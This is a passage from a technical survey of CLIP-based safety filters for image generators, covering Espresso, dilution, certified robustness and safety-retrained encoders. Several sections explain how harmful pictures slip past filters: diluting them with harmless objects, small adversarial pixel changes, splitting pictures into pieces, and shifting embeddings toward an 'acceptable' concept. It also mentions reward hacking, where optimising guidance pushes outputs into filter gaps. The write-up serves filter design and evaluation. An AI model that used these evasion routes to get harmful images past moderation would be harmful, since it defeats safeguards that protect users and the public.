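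*TEA* (2026) shows how much the choice of detector can matter. The unprotected FLUX.1-dev generator made pictures from one set of attack prompts, and the attack success rate on those pictures was 67.9% according to NudeNet and 11.5% according to LLaVAGuard. After erasure, many of the pictures that NudeNet still counted as successful attacks showed clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. LLaVAGuard assesses the picture as a whole, so it has no reason to flag bare skin alone, but it can also miss real cases. The gap between the two detectors doesn't show which is more accurate.

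Human raters can help to set a threshold. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) had five students label 2,000 pictures from each of ten erasure methods as nude or not. Their labels and the automatic detector both showed that the proposed method left less nudity than its rivals, but this agreement doesn't mean that the detector's absolute rate is right. Nudity is also easier to judge than most categories. The labellers of UnsafeBench agreed only moderately, so a calibration set for hate or harassment would need several raters per picture and a rule for resolving disagreements.

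## How harmful outputs fall outside the region

Some harmful pictures pass a filter because the designer left out a whole category, as the Stable Diffusion checker does with violence, or because averaging hid one of the concept's modes. Others can pass even when the reference point is well chosen. The harm may take up only a small part of the picture, tiny changes may have shifted the embedding, the encoder may represent the harm poorly, or the harm may depend on something outside the picture.

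The chance that a harmful picture falls into a gap in the region also depends on how the picture was made. Suppose a gap contains 1 in 1,000 of the harmful pictures that a generator makes. Ordinary use will rarely produce one of them, but a user who has found the gap can aim for it every time. Guidance or training that lowers the score can also push pictures into the gap, as in reward hacking, although nobody intends it.

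### Dilution

CLIP produces one embedding for the whole picture, so harmless detail can pull that embedding away from a harmful concept. Rando and colleagues described this effect, *dilution*, in 2022. For one kind of explicit scene with a lot of harmless surroundings, about half the pictures passed the Stable Diffusion checker.

The size of the effect follows from the finding that a scene's embedding is roughly a sum of one vector per object. Uselis and colleagues propose testing this further by subtracting one object's vector from the embedding and adding another's, which should match the embedding of the edited scene. For texts, sums of object vectors account for 90% to 92% of the variance, so a concept also makes up a smaller share of the embedding when the prompt is long.

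Let e₁ be the direction of a harmful object and e₂, …, e_n those of harmless ones, all perpendicular, with weights w_i. The part of the embedding that describes the content is then

$$u=\frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}},\qquad u\cdot e_1=\frac{w_1}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}.$$

Suppose an unrelated picture scores 0.15 against the forbidden text and a picture of the harmful object alone scores 0.28. A mixed scene scores 0.15 + 0.13·(u·e₁). With equal weights, a scene of four objects scores 0.215, one of ten scores 0.191, and one of eleven scores 0.189, just below a threshold of 0.19. If the harmful object has a third of the weight of each harmless object, a scene with only two harmless objects scores 0.180. Lowering the threshold to 0.17 would catch this picture but would also cause more false alarms.

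An object's weight in the embedding depends partly on its position in the image. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) broke CLIP's image embeddings down into words and compared two pictures that each showed a dog and a table. In the picture with the dog at the edge instead of the centre, "dog" was no longer among the heavily weighted words. The paper concludes that the embedding gives more weight to large, central objects. Explicit content may also get more weight than a background object of the same size, because captions tend to mention it. The example with equal weights could therefore overstate the problem.

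Embeddings of crowded scenes still hold some information about individual objects. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) trained linear classifiers to read the attributes of particular objects from embeddings of synthetic scenes. Their accuracy on images fell from about 0.9 with two objects to about 0.6 with many, still well above chance. As with binding, a trained classifier may recover some of the information that a plain distance misses.

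Dilution needs no adversary, since any busy street scene or crowded party has the same effect.

### Scoring the parts of a picture

Rando and colleagues suggested dividing a picture into segments and checking each one. In the example, a segment that contains only the harmful object scores 0.28 again, however much else is in the picture. The designer then blocks the picture if any segment scores above the threshold.

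More comparisons produce more false alarms, as they do with several reference points. Segments also lose their context, which can matter as much as the objects themselves.

Hang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious Image Analysis via Vision-Language Segmentation Fusion*, tested a version of the idea on 790 pictures of drugs, sex, violence and extremism. In their system, a segmentation model outlines the objects in a picture, and some outlines are merged into larger regions. A vision-language model then scores how likely each region is to belong to a harmful event, and the scores form a map of the picture. The system found 85.8% of the harmful elements that people had marked, and 78.1% of its detections were correct. Its recall was 27.4% higher than that of a vision-language model asked to locate the elements directly. Adversarial changes to the pictures lowered precision and recall by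 at most 10%.

These results support looking at parts, but they are weak evidence for scoring the parts with a frozen encoder, because a vision-language model did the scoring. They also don't show how many ordinary pictures the system would flag. Hang and colleagues themselves point out that a person, a medicine bottle and white powder may together suggest drug use, although none is clearly illegal alone. *VLMs Can Aggregate Scattered Training Patches* (2025) tested a more extreme loss of context. After an eight-way split of harmful pictures, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 9% of the pieces.

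### Espresso and its second concept

Espresso, the filter by Das and colleagues, compares a picture with an unacceptable concept and an acceptable one. For nudity the acceptable concept is "clean", for violence it is "peaceful", and for the robot R2D2 it is "robot". Let f be the picture's embedding and c_u and c_a those of the two concepts, all of length one. Espresso applies a softmax with CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, which gives the unacceptable concept a probability of

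$$g=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-100\,f\cdot(c_u-c_a)\big)}.$$

The filter blocks the picture when g is above 0.5, that is, when f·(c_u − c_a) is positive. The decision therefore depends only on the picture's position along the axis from the acceptable to the unacceptable concept.

This helps against dilution if the harmless objects are neutral, meaning equally similar to "violence" and "peaceful". Neutral objects cancel in the difference, so they shrink the lead of "violence" without reversing it. But harmless objects are often not neutral. If one violent object contributes 0.13 towards "violence" and each of nine others contributes 0.02 towards "peaceful", the total before rescaling is −0.05 and the picture passes.

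Adding an acceptable concept to a filter that has only an unacceptable one changes which direction in the embedding space the filter tests, but does not restrict an adversary more tightly. Both filters test one linear inequality, which leaves 767 of CLIP's 768 dimensions free. Das and colleagues argue instead that an adversary can move the embedding in any direction when the filter has only an unacceptable concept, and that adding an acceptable one restricts this.

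A picture might score 0.28 against the unacceptable concept and 0.20 against the acceptable one. Lowering both scores by 0.10 gets it past a single-concept filter with a threshold of 0.19, but not past Espresso. Raising only the acceptable score to 0.29 gets it past Espresso, while the single-concept filter still blocks it. The picture can remain harmful after either change. A designer could run both tests and block any picture that fails either, but this would cause more false alarms.

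Espresso also fine-tunes CLIP to push the two concepts apart, so its encoder is not strictly frozen. The fine-tuning uses ten prompts of each kind, with one picture per prompt. In a test on 50 adversarial pictures, it increased the lead of the unacceptable concept by about 64% for nudity and 56% for violence, but by only about 2% for each of four celebrities.

The table compares Espresso with MultiHeaded, the earlier filter with trained classifier heads on CLIP. The ranges cover five kinds of attack.

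| Share of unsafe pictures missed | MultiHeaded | Espresso | MultiHeaded, under attack | Espresso, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 39% | 14% | 0–95% | 0–40% |
| Violence | 90% | 20% | 50–91% | 8–38% |
| Disturbing | 89% | 53% | 30–100% | 2–70% |
| Hateful | 100% | 42% | 48–100% | 2–37% |

Espresso is clearly ahead on most of these tests, but we can't tell from the comparison whether the second concept is the reason. Das and colleagues left out the Stable Diffusion checker, the natural single-concept baseline, saying that MultiHeaded outperforms it, although the checker was slightly better on sexual content in UnsafeBench. Espresso's fine-tuning may also account for part of the difference.

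The miss rates are uncertain. The ordinary test pictures come from I2P prompts, which often produce harmless pictures. In the prototype experiments, Q16 flagged only 21% of the unprotected pictures from the hate prompts. If nobody checked each picture for harm, some of the pictures counted as misses were correct decisions. This would help to explain why Espresso missed fewer hateful pictures under every attack than with no attack.

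The violence filter also has a problem with false alarms. Das and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 8% on 200 ordinary captions, but in their tests for choosing training weights, the rate was 50% on another 100 captions from the same collection, with the same weights. Their measure of how well the pictures still match ordinary captions was 0.94 for the nudity filter and 0.59 for the violence filter, which also suggests that the violence filter blocks many harmless pictures.

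Das and colleagues also compared Espresso with seven concept-erasure methods, using a score where 1 means that the concept is fully present. Under the strongest attack, the average score for nudity was between 0.92 and 1.00 for the erasure methods and 0.00 for Espresso. Espresso's average for violence was 0.40. However, the scores came from an unmodified CLIP model that compared each picture with the same two concepts as Espresso. A picture that got past Espresso by moving towards "peaceful" would probably also get a low violence score.

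### What the certificate proves

Das and colleagues prove that Espresso's decision cannot change if an adversary shifts the picture's embedding by a small enough amount δ. For an unacceptable picture with embedding φ(x), before rescaling to length one, and a cut-off Γ, the bound is

$$\|\delta\|\le\left(1-\frac{100}{100+2(g-\Gamma)}\right)\|\varphi(x)\|.$$

The proof limits how fast g can change as the embedding moves. A softmax changes by at most a quarter of the change in either input, and each cosine changes more slowly when the embedding has a larger norm. Together these limits give the radius within which g must stay above Γ.

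The certified radius is small compared with the embeddings' average length of 17. In the reported measurements, the share of unsafe pictures with a certified correct decision fell by less than five percentage points for shifts below 0.07 and stayed above 50% for shifts below 0.15, which is less than 1% of the average length.

Most of this smallness comes from the formula. Since g cannot exceed 1, a cut-off of 0.5 limits the factor in brackets to 1 − 100/101, and the certified radius for an embedding of length 17 to 0.17, however obvious the violation. At this cut-off there is an exact alternative, because the boundary is a flat surface through the origin. The distance from an embedding to the surface is

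$$\frac{\varphi(x)\cdot(c_u-c_a)}{\|c_u-c_a\|}.$$

If the cosine for the unacceptable concept is 0.10 higher than for the acceptable one, and the cosine between the two concepts is 0.5, the distance is 1.7, ten times the largest radius the formula can give. Das and colleagues agree that their bound is loose, since acceptable and unacceptable pictures were at least 7 apart. They also found embeddings close to the boundary, where a shift of 0.028 could be enough to evade Espresso if it had not been fine-tuned.

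Even an exact radius would be a distance between embeddings, and, as with a margin in the score, a change to the picture too small to see may move its embedding that far. Das and colleagues reply that users of an image generator control only the prompt. In a preliminary test, they looked for prompts that would reproduce altered pictures that had evaded the filter. The pictures the generator produced differed considerably from the altered ones and did not evade the filter.

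This reply is reasonable when users can only type prompts, but it doesn't cover a filter on uploaded pictures or guidance that follows the encoder's own gradient.

Small random changes rarely move a harmful output outside the region. In the earlier example, changing each of 150,528 numbers by 0.01 in the worst direction lowered the similarity by 0.075. If each change has a random sign and all slopes are equally steep, most of the effects cancel and the similarity typically changes by about 0.0002, nearly 400 times less. This explains why random noise hardly affected the CLIP-based filters that Qu and colleagues tested. An optimiser follows the gradient, so it can still find the worst direction even without a malicious user.

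### Making the encoder less sensitive to small changes

Adversarial training can reduce the encoder's sensitivity. FARE, a method for fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder without labels, uses a frozen copy φ as the standard and trains a new version φ_θ to minimise

$$\sum_x\ \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|\varphi_\theta(z)-\varphi(x)\|^2.$$

For each picture x, training searches for the altered version z that moves the embedding furthest without changing any pixel value by more than ε. It then adjusts the encoder to bring the embedding of z back to the original embedding of x.

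Suppose a picture's embedding has length 17, and altering the picture moves the embedding by at most 0.5. Its cosine with any reference point then changes by at most about 0.03, so a filter margin of 0.03 would cover every such change. The 0.5 would be a measurement rather than a proven bound, because training only reduces the changes that its own search finds on the training pictures.

Because FARE trains an encoder to match the original embeddings, existing reference points remain usable, though their thresholds need checking. Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered images. Even a perfectly trained FARE encoder would keep CLIP's weaknesses with negation and binding, and it would dilute harmful content in the embedding as much as before.

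*Randomised smoothing* guarantees that a filter's decision stays the same under any sufficiently small change to a picture's pixel values. The filter adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the picture and takes the majority decision. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of all noisy copies would be blocked, the picture stays blocked after any change of length less than σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, this limit is 0.58. Changing each of the picture's 150,528 values by 0.01 produces a change of length 3.9, so the guarantee would not cover the small changes that defeated the CLIP-based filters. Each decision also requires many passes through the encoder.

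### Harm that depends on function or context

Some pictures are harmful because of how people can use them, even though nothing in them looks violent or sexual. *FVH-Bench* (2026) collected generated pictures of this kind and tested detectors on 500 that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless pictures of the same visual forms. Dedicated safety detectors caught between 1.6% and 44% of the harmful ones. Checking the pictures against a general safety policy caught more but still missed many.

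*FVH-Bench* instead breaks the judgement into conditions. Its detector checks whether the relevant content is present, whether the harm is substantial, and whether the picture itself supports the harm, then looks for context that makes the picture harmless. A single cosine similarity has no separate term for such an exception, so a clinical photograph can still score high against "nude".

People also disagree about what is harmful. In *Going PLACES* (2026), participants in the Global South submitted generated pictures that they considered harmful. ShieldGemma 2, a moderation model, rated 55.5% of them as safe. By default it scores only violence, sexual content and dangerous content, so it missed some pictures because they fall outside those categories. But among the participants' categories, it had the most trouble detecting sexually explicit pictures, which it does score. The participants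 may have used a different standard for harm, in which case a better encoder with the same threshold would still produce ratings that differ from theirs.

In other cases the harm comes from combining text with a picture. *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's report on its image generator, gives the example of a caption that names an animal next to a picture of a person from a marginalised group. The caption and the picture can each be harmless alone, so separate filters would pass both. During development, Google therefore used a classifier that takes both as input. As with consent, adding information to the input can help, but moving the threshold cannot.

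Harmful pictures can fall outside the region in all these ways by accident. Anyone who wants such a picture can also ask for it in plain terms.

### Retraining the encoder for safety

Another response is to change how the encoder represents harm. Safe-CLIP, from 2024, fine-tunes both of CLIP's encoders on safe pairs of pictures and captions and on unsafe versions of them. For an unsafe input x̄ with a safe counterpart x, the aim is

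$$\varphi_{\text{new}}(\bar x)\approx\varphi_{\text{old}}(x).$$

A generator that receives its prompts through such an encoder should treat a violent prompt like its peaceful counterpart. Developers can reuse the encoder in image generation, search and captioning without retraining each system.

However, this is the wrong change for a filter. If a violent picture gets the embedding of a peaceful one, the filter can no longer detect the violence from the picture's distance to "violence". Rando and colleagues suggested fine-tuning CLIP to give explicit content more weight, which is the opposite of what Safe-CLIP does.

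Redirection can also damage the rest of the space, lowering accuracy on ordinary classification. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) found that Safe-CLIP's training data paired some unsafe examples with safe ones that did not match them in meaning, and that training penalised safe alternatives that were closer. SafeR-CLIP instead redirects each unsafe input to its most compatible safe counterpart, which recovers some of the lost accuracy.

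HySAC keeps safe and unsafe content apart by arranging them in a hierarchy in hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the origin and so leaves room for the hierarchy to branch. A system can then move an unsafe query towards a safe region, and a filter can use an embedding's distance from the origin to recognise unsafe content. However, the old cosine thresholds have no meaning in this geometry.

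In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) correct a different fault in Safe-CLIP, which treated every generated caption and picture in its unsafe pairs as unsafe. But a caption about fraud may produce a picture of an ordinary office, and a harmless caption about an operating room may produce a disturbing picture. They built a collection of 195,000 examples, each with a real pair and a generated pair, and labelled the generated caption and picture separately.

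| Generated text | Generated picture | Share of pairs | What training does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52.3% | Redirects both and keeps them matched |
| Unsafe | Safe | 30.5% | Redirects only the text |
| Safe | Unsafe | 8.4% | Redirects only the picture |
| Safe | Safe | 8.8% | Keeps both close to the original CLIP |

Under Safe-CLIP's rule, 47.7% of these pairs would have at least one wrong label. A prompt filter that recognised every unsafe caption would still have let through about 14% of the unsafe pictures in this collection, because their captions were safe. It would also have blocked the safe pictures that came from 37% of the unsafe captions. These rates depend on how the researchers generated the data and will differ for real users.

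Poppi and colleagues report that their encoder led to fewer harmful outputs in search, image generation and captioning than earlier safety-trained encoders did, while remaining useful for ordinary content. They tested their selective training on both the old and the new data to separate its effect from that of the better labels. The method still depends on a list of 578 concepts in 28 categories, so harms outside the list may remain as they were in CLIP. They accept relying on a list because they consider a closed definition of safety infeasible.

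Editing CLIP without training has achieved much less so far. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, examined the attention heads of CLIP's image encoder, the parts that move information between patches of a picture. Each head has a matrix W that determines what information it moves, and this matrix has a singular value decomposition:

$$W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

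The head reads how much of the direction u_i is present and writes the direction v_i with strength σ_i. Gentile and colleagues matched each v_i with a few words, had a language model pick out the directions related to unsafe content, and set their σ_i to zero.

They tested the edited encoder on a search through mixed safe and unsafe material. The table shows how often the first ten results included the right safe item, which for unsafe queries is the safe counterpart.

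| Encoder | Safe text query | Safe picture query | Unsafe text query | Unsafe picture query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, unedited | 75.1% | 77.0% | 29.3% | 38.9% |
| OpenCLIP, edited | 74.5% | 77.3% | 29.5% | 40.4% |
| Safe-CLIP | 69.2% | 73.9% | 46.3% | 62.3% |

Gentile and colleagues describe the edit as an improvement, particularly for unsafe queries, but the gains on those queries are 0.2 and 1.5 percentage points. Safe-CLIP does far better on unsafe queries and somewhat worse on safe ones. The two models started from different versions of CLIP, so the exact differences are unreliable.

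The same editing technique worked well when Gentile and colleagues used it to remove directions related to backgrounds, raising accuracy on the hardest group of bird pictures from 47.9% to 70.6%. Unsafe content may be spread over more directions, or over parts of the network that they did not edit. They edited only attention heads in the image encoder, so an unsafe text query kept its original embedding.

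A developer who changes the encoder needs training data for each kind of harm, or at least a reliable way to find that harm inside the network, and has to recheck the encoder's ordinary abilities. A generator with a retrained text encoder can still use the original CLIP for its output filter. The filter then misses whatever CLIP misses, but it can recognise violence that the retrained encoder would represent as its peaceful counterpart.
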